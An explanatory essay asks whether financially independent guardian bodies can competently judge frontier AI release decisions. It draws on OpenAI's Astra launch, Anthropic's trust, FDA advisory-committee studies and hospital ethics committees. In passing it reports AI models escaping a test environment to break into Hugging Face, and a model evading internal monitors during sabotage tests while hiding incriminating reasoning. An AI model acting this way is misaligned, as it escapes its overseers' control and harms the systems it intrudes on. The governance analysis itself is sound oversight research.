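# Can people without financial stakes competently judge frontier model deployment decisions?

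## What is being decided, and who can overrule management?

A frontier model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that is among the most capable at the time. Companies that build these models include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. When a company finishes training one, someone has to make a deployment decision: whether to release the model, delay it, restrict it, add safeguards or withhold it. Someone also has to make this choice about using the model inside the company, often before any customer sees it.

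Managers ordinarily make deployment decisions, and they usually have a financial stake, meaning shares, options, profit-linked pay or business ties whose value depends on the company's success. OpenAI and Anthropic have both given some power to people who are supposed to be independent of the profits. These people sit on guardian bodies, which are trusts, boards or committees meant to protect a company's stated mission. Whether they can judge technical risk well enough to overrule management depends on what a release decision involves and what the company's rules allow them to do.

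### From finished training to launch

The most detailed public account of the steps is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI tracks dangerous abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research. In each area it has set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which it says it will require stronger safeguards. A model reaches the "High" threshold when it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and the "Critical" threshold when it creates an unprecedented kind of threat. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

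OpenAI starts with automated evaluations, and for each one it chooses in advance a score that would suggest the model has crossed a threshold. To learn what a determined attacker could get out of the model, testers use a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests and give it the best software tools available. OpenAI still treats the results as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a finished model. Staff put the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders. The panel can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or a round of attacks by expert testers.

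If the model has crossed a threshold, staff list the ways the harm could occur, match each with safeguards, and measure how well those safeguards work. A developer can train the model to refuse, monitor users and block those who misuse it, or limit an ability to customers it trusts. A second document, the Safeguards Report, contains an estimate of the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. The Safety Advisory Group considers whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and sends a recommendation to the chief executive or a designee, who decides.

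The word "sufficiently" leaves a great deal open. A test can establish that a model wrote a working cyberattack, but not how much remaining risk is tolerable. The panel also considers comparable models that other companies have already released. The size of harm that counts varies between documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, covers risks that include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses. Under the framework, OpenAI also records why it considers the risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undo that justification. This record may be the most useful part of the file for an outside reviewer, because managers have to state in it what would prove them wrong.

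### How OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI went through these steps quickly and publicly in the summer of 2026. On August 7, it announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity ability in an upcoming model, Astra (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. The company was already dealing with a July incident in which other OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. By August 18, it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026).

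OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, gave fuller evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Staff worried that some of these flaws had appeared in its training data, so they built another test from 20 flaws made public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led trials, it escaped a well-defended browser and ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

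The evidence on safeguards was good but incomplete. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that used tricks to obtain forbidden help with cyberattacks, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve still got past the model's own refusals, although OpenAI had other layers of protection. In another experiment, staff set very hard tasks and left the surrounding security systems as bait. Sol tried to get into those systems in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to commit sabotage. OpenAI published these findings on September 3, the day it released the model and 27 days after its first warning. Neither September announcement names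 the person or body that approved the release.

OpenAI's 2025 framework also did not specify the safeguards and security controls that a Critical model would need. OpenAI had promised to halt further development of such a model until it had specified them, and it expected to update the framework before reaching that level. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, objected that the company labelled Astra Critical without having made the update and was improvising its protections. OpenAI had announced in August that it would revise the framework. The protections may still have been adequate, but the objection is serious for outside reviewers, because without a written standard to compare the evidence with, they have to work out what the standard should be while the launch date approaches.

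### Why the choice is rarely yes or no

OpenAI combined several of the options when it launched Astra. It delayed parts of the model's development and release, added safeguards, and then made most of the model broadly available. It first gave the strongest cybersecurity features to a small group of testers, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported, and planned to extend them later to people who defend computer systems. Accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk get a model that refuses more. OpenAI warned that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security work.

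Most disagreements between managers and a guardian body are therefore likely to be about the terms of a release. The body might accept a release but want another month of testing or a smaller group of first users. Arguing over conditions takes more technical knowledge than refusing outright, because whoever proposes a condition needs some idea of whether it would reduce the risk.

A company can also keep a model internal, but that is not necessarily safe. The models that attacked Hugging Face were in testing and had no outside customers. OpenAI now requires a model to pass an alignment evaluation, which checks whether it behaves as its developers intend, before employees may use it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with their own protections. The company has also moved the point of decision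 earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case (an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use), before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. A guardian body that hears about a model only shortly before launch will have missed some of the riskiest choices.

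### Public benefit corporations and guardian bodies

In an ordinary American corporation, the stockholders elect the directors and can remove them or sue them for neglecting their duties. The directors appoint the chief executive. OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests with a stated public purpose. Their directors can therefore hold back a profitable model for the public's sake. But as Anthropic itself argued when it announced its trust, the legal form permits directors to weigh the public interest without making them accountable to the public. The rights to elect, remove and sue them still belong to stockholders. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained a stricter rule for its directors, who may consider only the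 mission in safety and security decisions.

A guardian body is meant to supply the missing accountability, and it can be a purpose trust, a nonprofit board or a safety committee. A purpose trust holds property for a stated purpose rather than for named people, as an ordinary trust does. One example is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove directors. Its trustees own no Anthropic shares. A nonprofit board governs a charity that controls the company, as the OpenAI Foundation's board does. A safety committee is a smaller group of directors with a narrower task. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board and oversees safety across the organisation.

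The table shows who takes part in a release decision at Anthropic and OpenAI. The Anthropic entries are based on the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, and its description of the trust. The OpenAI entries combine the 2025 framework with Not For Private Gain's account of the restructuring agreements, which are more recent than the framework.

| Company | Who | Employees or outsiders | Part in the decision |
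|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Employees | Assesses the evidence and recommends |
| OpenAI | Chief executive or designee | Employee | Decides |
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee | Outsiders (part-time directors) | Reviews; can require safeguards, a delay or a halt |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation board | Mostly outsiders, nearly all of them also directors of the company | Appoints and can remove the company's directors |
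| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Employees | Decide |
| Anthropic | Board of directors | Employees and outsiders | Learns of the decision afterwards; must approve in one special case |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Outsiders | Learns of the decision afterwards; must approve in the same case; elects a majority of the board |

Anthropic's special case arises when it relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that its models add relatively little to the danger other companies' models already pose. The board and the trust then approve a Risk Report. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months and does not tie them to individual launches.

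Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI have no purpose trust or nonprofit above them. The boards that ultimately control them answer to shareholders in the usual way.

### Advising, delaying, forbidding and replacing

Press reports and company statements often describe all of these arrangements as "oversight", a word that covers four different powers. The weakest is the power to advise, which is the only one OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has. The chief executive may reject its recommendations or decide without waiting for them.

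A body with the power to delay a release can hold it up until managers deal with a concern, while a body with the power to forbid a release can refuse it even after managers have answered every question and still want to proceed. In practice, a long enough delay can have the same effect as a prohibition, because it may make the model commercially worthless. Members can justify a delay by pointing to a missing test or an unexplained result, but to justify a prohibition they must be prepared to say that the remaining risk is too high, and to defend that view against specialists who know the model better than they do.

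OpenAI's committee has held all three of these powers in turn. When OpenAI (2024) set it up in May 2024, it could only make recommendations, and its members included the chief executive and five senior employees. That September, OpenAI announced an independent committee with authority to delay a release in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Since the 2025 restructuring, the committee has also been able to require a halt.

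The power to replace a company's leaders affects deployment decisions indirectly. Anthropic's trustees can elect new directors, who could appoint a different chief executive, who could then make a different decision. That process is slow compared with a release like OpenAI's Astra, which went from first warning to launch in 27 days. The power may still influence a release if managers expect the body to use it, and replacing leaders can also affect every later decision. Members with this power need to judge whether the company's leaders are honest and careful about risk over a period of years, which someone might do well without being able to interpret a cybersecurity benchmark. Anthropic designed its trust with this in mind, expecting the board to make the consequential decisions and the trustees to focus on long-range issues and extreme events.

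### Competence and authority

To judge competently, a body of this kind needs expertise, information, and enough staff and time. Expertise means being able to understand the evidence and see its weak points. With Astra, a member had to understand why a perfect score on ExploitBench was less informative than it looked, and why a model is hard to assess when it behaves better in tests but is also better at evading monitors.

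An expert on the body who sees only a summary may never learn which tests failed or how strongly employees disagreed about the results. At both companies, the employees who run the tests also write the reports, so the body starts with the facts management selected unless it has another source.

Part-time members cannot read thousands of pages of test records in the weeks before a launch. They need staff to read the records for them, starting early enough for the findings to affect the decision.

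Competence to judge a release is separate from authority to stop it. The Safety Advisory Group probably comes closer to full competence than any group of outsiders could, because its members work at the company and receive the test reports directly. But OpenAI's leadership appoints them for one-year terms and can overrule them. A committee of outsiders might instead have a clear right to stop a release but nobody to check the Safeguards Report. It could then accept management's account or refuse on instinct, but it would have no good way to tell which would be the mistake.

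## Does having no money at stake make a person a better judge?

The usual argument for keeping shares away from the people who judge a release is that money biases judgement, often without the person noticing. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) describes experiments in which students read the same file from a real lawsuit over a road accident and guessed what a judge would award. Students playing the plaintiff guessed much higher than students playing the defendant, although everyone could earn a bonus for accuracy. Pairs who learned their roles only after reading the file agreed on a settlement more often. Researchers call this self-serving bias, a tendency to find evidence more convincing when it favours oneself. The bias seems to form while people read, so a later promise to be fair may not remove it.

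Auditors face a similar problem because they check the accounts of the companies that pay them. In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010), Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman reported that participants' private estimates shifted towards the side they worked for, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. The participants apparently believed their own biased figures.

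People are also poor at noticing when a financial interest biases them. The New York Times' *Doctors' Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (2014) described a survey in which 5% of radiation oncologists thought gifts might affect them, while a third thought gifts would affect other radiation oncologists. In another study, most doctors who attended all-expenses-paid events about new drugs said the trip would not influence them, but their prescriptions for those drugs nearly tripled. A manager with shares in an AI company could therefore sincerely say that a model is safe enough while still being biased towards release.

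### What a stake pays for

A financial stake also gives people a reason to put effort into the judgement. An employee with shares loses money if a reckless release ruins the company, and works close to the evidence every day. A trustee on a fixed fee loses little by skimming the file. But shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, while a severe accident could kill thousands of people who own none, so owning shares gives someone a financial reason to care only about harm that would lower the share price.

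The people who know a field best have usually earned money in it, by working for its companies, advising them or accepting their research grants. A rule against all such ties may exclude the people most able to find a flaw in a safety report.

### Comparing a biased insider with an unreliable outsider

Statisticians have a simple way to compare someone who leans in one direction with someone who is merely unreliable. Suppose a release carries some true level of risk, and a judge estimates it. Over many releases, the judge's average error is the bias. The estimates also scatter around that average, and the variance (the square of the standard deviation) measures how widely. The average of the squared errors is then:

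mean squared error = bias² + variance

The formula works because each error is a constant lean plus a random part that averages zero. Squaring that sum produces a term that multiplies the two parts together, and this term also averages zero, so it drops out of the average squared error.

The numbers in the table are illustrative. The insider knows the model well but rates its risk 1 unit too low on average. The outsider has no bias but understands the model much less. The supported outsider is the same person with good staff and access to the evidence. The last three columns are based on the assumptions that errors follow a bell curve and that a judge clears any model whose estimated risk falls below a fixed limit.

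| Judge | Bias | Standard deviation | Mean squared error | Clears a model 0.5 above the limit | Clears a model 2 above the limit | Blocks a model 0.5 below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 84% | 2% | under 1% |
| Outsider | 0 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 37% | 9% | 37% |
| Supported outsider | 0 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 27% | under 1% | 27% |

The unsupported outsider does worse than the insider overall, despite having no bias. An unbiased outsider needs a standard deviation below about 1.12 to beat the insider, and good support lowers this outsider's to 0.8. Studies of company boards likewise suggest that outside directors help most when they can get information easily.

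The insider does worst on a model slightly above the limit, approving it 84% of the time. But the insider almost never blocks an acceptable model, while the supported outsider blocks more than a quarter of those just below the limit. Squared error counts wrongful approvals and wrongful blocks equally when the errors are the same size. If a dangerous release would be much worse than a needless delay, the insider's bias toward approval is a more serious problem than the score of 1.25 indicates.

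The comparison also assumes that nobody can correct for the insider's bias. If a guardian body knew the bias was exactly 1, it could add 1 to each of the insider's estimates and score 0.25, the best of all. In practice, no one has a record of true risks to measure the bias against. The bias probably grows when a competitor is about to launch, and managers who expect a correction could lower their estimates further to offset it.

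Assuming the outsider has zero bias is also generous. An outsider who knows a model only through management's summary may pick up management's bias along with the facts. An outsider with the insider's full bias and a standard deviation of 1.5 would score 3.25. The same problem limits the value of having several members. If three unsupported outsiders made independent errors, their average estimate would score 0.75, better than the insider's, but people who have all read the same summary tend to make the same mistakes.

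The formula applies only to estimating the risk. Deciding how much risk is tolerable is partly a question of values, so there is no correct number to measure error against. A financial stake can influence that decision too.

### Votes on drug advisory committees

The closest field evidence comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which asks committees of outside experts, mostly doctors and scientists, whether to approve particular drugs. The members vote in public, and the agency makes the final decision. Some members have financial ties to the company whose drug is under review or to its competitors, so researchers can compare their votes with those of colleagues who had no such ties and heard the same evidence.

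Lurie, Almeida and colleagues (*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, 2006) collected the records of 221 FDA drug advisory committee meetings held from 2001 to 2004, and could analyse votes on a specific drug at 76 of them. Within each divided meeting, they compared members with and without financial ties. Members with any tie were 10% more likely to vote for the drug, and members with a tie to a competitor were 20% more likely. Members with a tie to the sponsor appeared less likely to vote for it, but that estimate came from only 11 meetings and was too uncertain to rely on. Removing everyone with a tie would have made the margin less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight, but would not have reversed the result at any meeting.

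Lurie and colleagues also described a more dramatic case from 2005, outside their sample, in which a committee considered the risks of three painkillers. Members who had received consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56% among members without ties. If the members with ties had not voted, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

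The finding about competitors is odd, because someone with money in a rival company should want the drug to fail. Lurie and colleagues suggested that any financial tie might be a sign of a generally friendly attitude to industry. The FDA instead concluded that members were voting against their own financial interests, and hired a consultancy to extend the study. *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009) analysed 172 meetings and found no evidence that members voted in their own financial interests. Removing members with financial ties would have changed the outcome at seven meetings, six of which involved a deadlocked vote.

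*Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011, separating members with ties only to the sponsor from those with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors. The estimated odds of a favourable vote were 1.49 times as high for members tied only to the sponsor as for members with no ties, and 4.97 times as high for members who served on an advisory board for the sponsor alone. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors did not differ detectably from members with none.

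The New York Times reported that FDA advisory committee members overall had a 52% chance of voting in the sponsor's favour, compared with 63% for those with financial ties only to the sponsor and 84% for those who served only on the sponsor's advisory board. Owning a share of only the sponsoring company was also associated with greater odds of a favourable vote, according to Milbank's press release on the study, *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2016).

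This is fairly good evidence that an exclusive tie goes with favourable votes, but weaker evidence that it causes them, since a drug company presumably invites researchers onto its advisory board partly because they already think well of its work. Still, the advisory-board result should worry anyone designing a guardian body. Trustees and committee members also spend years advising the leaders of a single company, and may come to see its problems as those leaders do. Someone who has worked with several AI developers might judge more impartially than someone loyal to one.

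Later research raises a problem with excluding everyone who has a financial tie. Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found a weak link between ties and approval votes under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, but the opposite under a broader one. Expertise predicted members' votes better than ties did. They also reported that after Congress effectively excluded conflicted members, the committees' average expertise fell sharply and members became more likely to vote for approval. Perhaps less expert members found it harder to challenge the sponsor's presentation. If so, choosing members of an AI company's guardian body for their independence alone could make it more lenient.

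Kyle and Camara, in *Experts and Financial Ties*, came closest to measuring both parts of the formula. They used a statistical model to estimate each member's skill separately from the bias that came with financial ties. Members with ties were more likely to vote for a drug, but they were also more skilled, published more, and won more public research grants. Removing the ties would have changed the chance of a favourable vote only slightly.

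The FDA decides case by case whether to let an advisory committee member with a conflict of interest take part, and can do so when the need for that person's expertise outweighs the conflict, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026). In January 2025, it made an exception for a member who owned $25,000 to $50,000 of stock in two competing companies. Such exceptions are fairly rare. Across 17 meetings on opioids and related drugs, the FDA issued 496 invitations and granted one financial waiver, while members sat out 15 times because of conflicts. Medicine has many university experts who can replace them, but frontier AI probably has far fewer, because a lot of the relevant knowledge is inside the companies.

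The stakes in these studies were also small. Ackerley and colleagues found that 83% of the consulting ties members disclosed were worth $10,000 or less, and the agency had already kept out people with the most serious conflicts. Anthropic's May 2026 funding round valued the company at $965 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust that controls its board*), so one hundred-thousandth of it would be worth almost $10 million. A holding that large could have a much greater effect than any seen in the drug votes.

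The evidence is mixed. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (2026) reviewed 18 studies, several of which found no significant link between members' ties and their votes. The link was much stronger for members of the public who spoke at the meetings. Those with financial ties had three to six times the odds of testifying favourably. Speakers did not go through the screening that committee members did, and sponsors paid for some of them to travel there. A guardian body should probably be at least as careful about who briefs it as about who sits on it.

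### Why votes do not reveal who was right

Members tied to the sponsor voted in its favour 63% of the time, compared with 52% for the average member, but this doesn't necessarily mean they were biased. If 65% of the drugs before the committees deserved approval, the members with ties were closer to the right rate than the average member. If only 45% did, they were further away. The voting records alone don't show how many drugs deserved approval.

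Golec and Cooper (2015), in *FDA Advisory Committees*, tried to get around this by comparing votes with the FDA's final decisions. They found that members with ties were about 40% less likely than others to disagree with an eventual approval, and suggested that excluding such members might lower the committees' quality. (The board overseeing the institute that published the report included a lawyer from the drug company Pfizer.) However, the FDA hears the committee's advice before it decides, and from 2010 to 2021 it acted in line with that advice in most cases, according to *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*. Agreement with the FDA therefore partly measures influence over it. Golec and Cooper also used share prices to estimate what informed investors had expected, and found that members with and without ties disagreed with those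 expectations equally often.

A better test would be to follow each approved drug for years and count the patients it helped and harmed. That still couldn't assess the drugs the agency rejected, since few patients ever took them. Model releases have the same problem. If a guardian body blocks a model, nobody finds out what the model would have done, and if a released model causes no disaster, the decision may have been sound or lucky. Members could serve for years without learning whether they are too strict or too lenient.

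### What counts as having no stake

Someone who owns no shares in an AI company can still gain or lose from its decisions. A fixed fee does not rise with sales, but a panel member who depends on it may hesitate to offend whoever controls reappointment. Friendship can have the same effect. The FDA treats a member's close relationship with a party to a meeting as an "appearance issue" and has to decide whether the member may still take part.

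Reputation can bias a person's judgment in either direction. *The Infectious Diseases Society of America Lyme guidelines*, a critique of how medical panels write treatment advice, lists career advancement and personal recognition among panellists' competing interests. Researchers who have built careers on a theory are likely to resist evidence against it. A safety researcher who has warned about AI for 20 years might be too quick to see danger in a test result, and a famous AI enthusiast might be too slow to see it. In the illustrative model, a bias of about 0.78 in either direction would eliminate the supported outsider's advantage over the insider.

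People can have an indirect stake in a decision through organisations they care about. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, studied the patient and consumer representatives on FDA committees. These representatives seldom have direct ties to drug companies. But at 38% of 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022, at least one was active in an advocacy group that drug companies helped fund. At 11% of meetings, the group's donors included the sponsor of the drug under review, and the representatives often did not disclose their connection to the group. Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether these connections changed any votes.

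OpenAI's structure contains a much larger stake of this kind. Not For Private Gain values the OpenAI Foundation's shares in the company at close to $200 billion. The Foundation's directors cannot spend this money on themselves, but they decide which charitable causes it supports, and they would have less to give away if OpenAI's value fell. A director who cares deeply about those causes might feel that loss more strongly than a loss on a small personal shareholding.

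The prospect of a job is harder to see because the benefit comes after the judgement. In January 2026, Anthropic announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the Supreme Court of California, had joined its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it described as an independent body. In August, he left the trust to become the company's first chief global affairs officer, reporting to its president, Daniela Amodei (Dastin, 2026, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy as Trump tensions persist*). His experience in law and international affairs is an obvious qualification for the post, and the move alone does not suggest that he was a lenient trustee. But it shows the remaining trustees that a senior job at the company is a possible next step, and the managers who could offer one are the people whose decisions they oversee. A waiting period of a few years before a former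 trustee could take such a job would weaken the incentive, but it might also put off some good candidates.

Business ties can also create conflicts of interest. Not For Private Gain points out that two people who joined both of OpenAI's boards after the restructuring, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are OpenAI customers. OpenAI profiles both companies on its website. A customer may want a more capable model quickly and good relations with its supplier, but an unsafe model could also damage its business. The conflict is probably milder than owning OpenAI shares, especially if the customer could easily switch to another developer.

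Under OpenAI's restructuring agreements, a majority of its directors must be independent, but the board itself decides whether an outside relationship compromises a director's independence. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to name the directors it considers independent and explain the standard it used. Similarly, the FDA withdrew its published guidance on judging members' financial conflicts in 2019 and, according to the Government Accountability Office, had not replaced it by March 2026. But the agency must publish each financial waiver before the meeting, with the size of the member's interest and the reason for the exception. An AI company could publish the same details for every member of its guardian body who has a business tie to the company.

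## What do hospital committees show about outsiders judging technical risk?

Excluding people with financial conflicts doesn't ensure that those who remain are competent. For more than 60 years, medicine has had committees judge difficult cases from outside the team doing the work. In the 1960s, a committee in Seattle chose which patients would receive dialysis, which uses a machine to clean the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. Hospital ethics committees advise doctors and families who disagree about a patient's care. Data monitoring boards examine a clinical trial's results while it is running and can recommend ending it.

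| Body | Who sits on it | What members see | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle dialysis committee | Six lay people and a surgeon | Case histories without names, written by each candidate's own doctor | Treatment for anyone they don't choose |
| Hospital ethics committee | Mostly doctors, nurses and other hospital staff | The patient's records, and often the staff and family in person | Usually nothing, because they advise |
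| Data monitoring board | Specialist doctors and statisticians | Results so far for each treatment group | The trial, if its sponsor or funder accepts their recommendation |

### The Seattle dialysis committee

In 1960, Belding Scribner, a kidney specialist at the University of Washington, devised a plastic tube that stayed in a patient's arm, so doctors could connect the same blood vessels to a dialysis machine repeatedly. Until then, permanent kidney failure had always been fatal. The Seattle Artificial Kidney Center opened in 1962 with three beds and room for up to 12 patients, but 60 people needed treatment, according to University of Washington Magazine's *A stroke of genius saved countless lives with dialysis*.

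The doctors didn't want to choose among their own patients, so they divided the work. Alexander (1962) reported in LIFE magazine that a board of doctors first removed candidates who were medically or psychiatrically unsuitable. Seven other people then chose among the rest: a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labour leader and a surgeon. The county medical society appointed them, and they served anonymously and without pay. Two kidney specialists briefed them, promised never to ask them for a medical decision, and offered to attend later meetings as advisers. The banker told Alexander that he still didn't know how a kidney works.

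His ignorance mattered less because the doctors had already dealt with the medical questions. The committee had to decide whom to save when every remaining candidate could benefit, and medical training doesn't answer that. But the doctors mixed a moral judgement into their medical advice. They recommended rejecting everyone over 45 because older patients were more likely to develop complications. They also recommended rejecting children, partly because the treatment might terrify them or stunt their growth, and partly because accepting them would mean turning away parents with families to support. That last reason is a judgement about whose life should come first. Something similar could happen at an AI company if staff decided that some risks were too remote to test and sent outsiders results only for the others.

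The doctors gave the committee no standard for choosing patients. "We really dumped it on them," one doctor said later. The members made their own list of factors, including age, sex, number of dependants, income, emotional stability, education and future potential. They also limited treatment to residents of Washington State, whose taxes had helped pay for the research.

Alexander reconstructed one meeting from the members' memories. The committee had two places for five candidates. The banker proposed eliminating a housewife from Walla Walla, whose husband could not afford to move the family to Seattle. The surgeon took a businessman's church work as a sign of moral strength. The labour leader argued that a widow with three children would find a new husband more easily than a very young widow with six. After an hour and a half, the committee chose the businessman and an aircraft worker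 with six children over the housewife, a chemist and an accountant.

The published accounts provoked strong criticism. In a 1967 law review article, David Sanders and Jesse Dukeminier argued that the members were measuring people by middle-class suburban values, as Sanford recounts in *What Scribner Wrought*. They wrote that the Pacific Northwest was no place for "a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys". They didn't claim to know the best way to choose, but they preferred each of the other criteria they considered to comparing candidates' social worth case by case. At their first meeting, the members themselves had discussed drawing straws.

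It isn't clear that doctors choosing alone would have done better. *Harveian Oration 2025*, a lecture on the history of kidney medicine, calls the Seattle committee an "unsatisfactory experiment". But it also describes the views of Shaldon, an early dialysis doctor in Britain, who thought the best candidates had a stable marriage, their own home, private transport and sufficient income. The lack of agreed criteria may have been a bigger problem than the members' lack of medical training. *Use of the 'Accountability for Reasonableness' Approach to Improve Fairness in Accessing Dialysis* describes a South African programme that later tried to fix this by writing down its priorities in advance. Doctors, lay people, lawyers, ethicists and patients helped draft the guidelines, the public could see how the selection worked, and patients could appeal.

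Some of the Seattle members were more worried about their information. The state official said that they were making life-or-death decisions almost by intuition. Their only source was each candidate's own doctor, who knew that an awkward answer might lead the committee to reject the patient. Some doctors also wrote more persuasive case histories than others. By late 1962, the committee had agreed to hire its own social worker, vocational counsellor and psychiatrist. Alexander wondered whether these employees would bring their own prejudices and end up choosing the patients themselves. A guardian body that hires staff to check management's reports could likewise come to depend on the staff's judgment.

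The committee also helped the doctors by taking responsibility for decisions they found unbearable. The banker said its function was to take the pressure off them, and the surgeon said he slept better after these decisions than after decisions about his own patients. That relief may have been humane in Seattle, but it would be dangerous at an AI company, where managers could cite an independent body's approval as a reason to worry less about a release, even if its members had relied entirely on the managers' own account.

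Nobody could check afterwards whether the committee had chosen well. It selected ten of the first 17 patients it considered, and the other seven died, according to the magazine Governing. The committee stopped choosing patients once everyone medically suitable could be treated, in 1967 according to University of Washington Magazine or 1971 according to Sanford.

### Ethics committees in hospitals

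Most American hospitals now have an ethics consultation service, a person or group that helps when staff, patients or relatives disagree about what to do. A typical question is whether to keep a dying patient on a ventilator. *Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals* (Fox, Danis and colleagues, 2021) surveyed a random sample of 600 general hospitals and compared the answers with those from an earlier survey (Fox, Myers and Pearlman, 2007). The response rate was 77%, compared with 87% in the earlier survey.

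| | 1999–2000 | 2017–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals with an ethics consultation service | 81% | 86% |
| Median number of cases per service in a year | 3 | 3 |
| Estimated cases nationwide in a year | 35,000 | 68,000 |
| Practitioners with a fellowship or graduate degree in bioethics | 5% | 8% |
| Practitioners who learned under formal supervision | 41% | 40% |
| Practitioners who taught themselves | 45% | 41% |
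| Services with a formal process for evaluating their work | 28% | 19% |
| Respondents who considered the funding sufficient | 83% | 57% |

Bioethicists had described the earlier results as a wake-up call and responded with practice standards, study guides and a certification programme. Almost two decades later, the typical practitioner was no better trained. The rise from 5% to 8% was too small to rule out chance, and fewer services were checking their own work. Most of the growth in cases came from large hospitals. Hospitals with at least 500 beds had a median of 32 cases a year, while those with fewer than 100 beds had one. People who see only a few cases a year get little practice. Members of an AI company's guardian body would probably have the same problem, since each company releases only a few major models a year.

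These services also have little staff time. Danis, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Health care ethics programs in U.S. Hospitals*, used the same survey to study hospitals' wider ethics programmes, which also teach staff and review policies. Each programme had an average of 11 people, but eight of them spent less than an hour a week on it. Only 6% of hospitals had anyone working on ethics full-time. After removing implausible answers, Danis and colleagues found that 71% of hospitals paid nobody specifically for this work. Almost half of respondents named a shortage of time, money, staff or training as their greatest challenge, and another third said that colleagues didn't use the service enough.

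Ethics consultants have good access to evidence. They often or always read the patient's medical record in 93% of hospitals with an active service, and spoke privately with the clinical staff in 91%. They can therefore compare what a doctor tells them with the doctor's own notes.

But ethics consultants can usually only advise, and the doctors and the family still decide. On average, consultants recommended a single course of action in 46% of cases, described a range of acceptable ones in 50%, and made no recommendation in the rest. One respondent told Danis and colleagues that it would help if doctors took the committee seriously when its advice conflicted with their own inclinations.

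In a trial published in 2003, Lawrence Schneiderman and colleagues tested whether ethics consultation makes a difference. They enrolled 551 adults in intensive care at seven American hospitals. In each case, people disagreed about the patient's treatment because of their values, or were likely to. The researchers randomly assigned patients to usual care or to an offer of ethics consultation. The consultants explained the ethical issues, discussed the medical facts and the patient's wishes, and helped the people involved agree or state clearly where they disagreed.

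Among patients who died in hospital, those in the consultation group had spent an average of 8.7 days there, compared with 11.6 in the other group. Nanavaty, in *Benefits of Ethics Consultation When Life-Sustaining Treatments are Unlikely to be Beneficial*, also reported fewer days in intensive care (6.4 against 7.9) and on a ventilator (6.5 against 8.2). Consultation did not affect how many patients died. Schneiderman and colleagues therefore concluded that consultation had reduced treatment that was unlikely to help. A later review of research on intensive care, *Non-Pharmacological Interventions for Minimizing Physical Restraints Use in Intensive Care Units*, described pooled evidence that stays were about 1.2 days shorter with consultation and that deaths were unaffected.

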